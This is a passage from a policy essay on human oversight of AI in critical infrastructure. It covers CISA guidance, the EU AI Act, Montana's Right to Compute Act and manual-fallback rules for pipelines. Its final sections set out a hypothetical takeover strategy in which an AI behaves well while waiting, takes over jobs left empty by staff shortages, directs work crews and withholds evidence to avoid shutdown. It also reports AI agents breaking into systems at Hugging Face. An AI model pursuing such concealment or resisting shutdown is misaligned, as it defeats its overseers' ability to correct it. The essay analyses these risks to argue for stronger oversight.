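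That last recommendation would add a human chokepoint, but at the laboratory. So would following the agencies' warning against relying only on other AI systems to watch a model under test. The head of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that the leading companies relied almost entirely on AI to monitor tests, because a test produces more data than people can read. Control rooms may have the same problem if they give AI more of their operators' work.

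The government has also been hiring. CISA had added more than 200 staff by late November and expected to add over 400 more, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. It had lost nearly 1,000 since January 2025, so these hires might not restore its earlier size. The new staff could help utilities plan for manual operation, but they won't run the infrastructure when a control room's screens fail.

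CISA's November alert is more relevant to operators. It advises naming the staff who may contain an attack, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, but this only gives authority to existing employees. None of these responses required an infrastructure operator to hire a worker, keep a manual control or add an approval. That isn't very surprising, since Hugging Face and Medicare run computer services, not pumps or breakers. A similar incident at a power company might lead to a different response, but there is no example yet.

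### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations using them must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

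Even then, the Act won't require a person in the loop to approve each action. A person on the loop, who watches the AI and can stop it, may be enough. The Act does create a strict human chokepoint when AI identifies someone from a distance by their face or other physical traits. Two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers wrote no such rule for the grid, and it would have been unworkable for relays and other fast controls.

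In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other agencies published joint principles advising operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can grow before anyone notices them. The agencies wrote that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, and they advised operators to set thresholds at which control passes back from the AI. But all of this guidance is voluntary.

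Montana came close to requiring companies to be able to restore human control of any critical infrastructure that AI controlled in whole or in part. Under a bill in the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the company using the AI would have had to be able to disable it and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". It would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without AI and review that plan every year.

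Legislators removed both duties before the governor signed the act on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) now requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the company writes after it has started using the AI. A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. This requirement applies only if the AI makes or substantially shapes a "consequential decision", a term the act doesn't define.

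The rest of the act may make it harder to restore the duty. The act mainly protects a right to own and use computing resources, which the state may restrict only when demonstrably necessary and in a way narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The draft gave the ability to return a facility to human control as an example of such an interest, but in the final text the Montana Legislature replaced it with ensuring that the facility has a risk management policy. A state regulator could still argue that public safety justifies requiring manual controls, but would not have the draft's example in the law to support the argument.

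Older safety rules, written without AI in mind, can require more than this. Federal rules require American gas pipeline companies to practice falling back to manual operation, according to Hammer. Regulators proposed fining Colonial Pipeline over its plans for manual shutdown and restart, which suggests they are prepared to enforce such requirements. These rules have an advantage over rules about AI because they apply no matter what disables the control system, and nobody has to prove that the software counts as AI.

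### Human labour as a limit on an AI takeover

Some writers on AI risk worry that a future system might try to take control from people. One reason to doubt that it could succeed is that AI runs in data centres, which depend on power stations, cooling equipment and spare parts that people maintain. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, lists the ability to keep going without human maintenance among the capabilities an AI would need to wipe out humanity. On this view, every job that still requires manual work by people limits what an AI can do against their wishes, and workers could defend against it by going on strike.

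An AI seeking control would have no reason to attack the grid while it still needed the grid's workers. A visible attack would leave it with less control, because people would switch systems off, send crews to the substations and pause the training of new models, as OpenAI did after its agents' much smaller break-ins. Staff shortages would help it more. Whenever an epidemic or a war left jobs unfilled, managers would have legitimate reasons to give those jobs to AI, and the AI would only have to do them well. This is an argument about what a capable and patient system would do. It isn't evidence that any existing system has such a plan, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not very discreet.

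If the reply is right, years of good behaviour at the dispatch desk would be weak evidence that an AI could be trusted, because an AI waiting for a better moment to act would behave the same way. Slow physical automation would still limit such an AI. Even if it had taken over every dispatcher's console, it would need people to replace transformers, and it could not easily threaten them without revealing itself.

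An AI might not have to threaten line crews to get their labour, because they already go where the control room sends them. An AI doing the dispatcher's job could send them too, and most of its instructions would be sensible. The need for human labour limits an AI only if the workers can recognise a bad instruction, check it with another person and refuse.

RAND has also explored an AI crisis through tabletop exercises. In its "Robot Insurgency" scenario, participants play senior US officials during a large cyberattack and don't know at first who or what is behind it. Such a game can bring out the decisions officials would face, but it can't show how a real AI would behave or whether a real substation would still work by hand. Officials may want their own AI running to help defend the grid if a foreign state is responsible, but they may need to shut it down if the AI itself is responsible.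 They could lose the chance to do so if they wait until they are certain.

Officials' decision to shut down an AI in a crisis would depend partly on whether people could run the infrastructure without it. Officials who know that crews can keep water and power going by hand for a few weeks can shut the AI down on suspicion and accept the risk of being wrong. If nobody can run the system without the AI, they will need much stronger proof before they act, and an AI that wanted to stay in control would have a strong reason to keep that proof from them.
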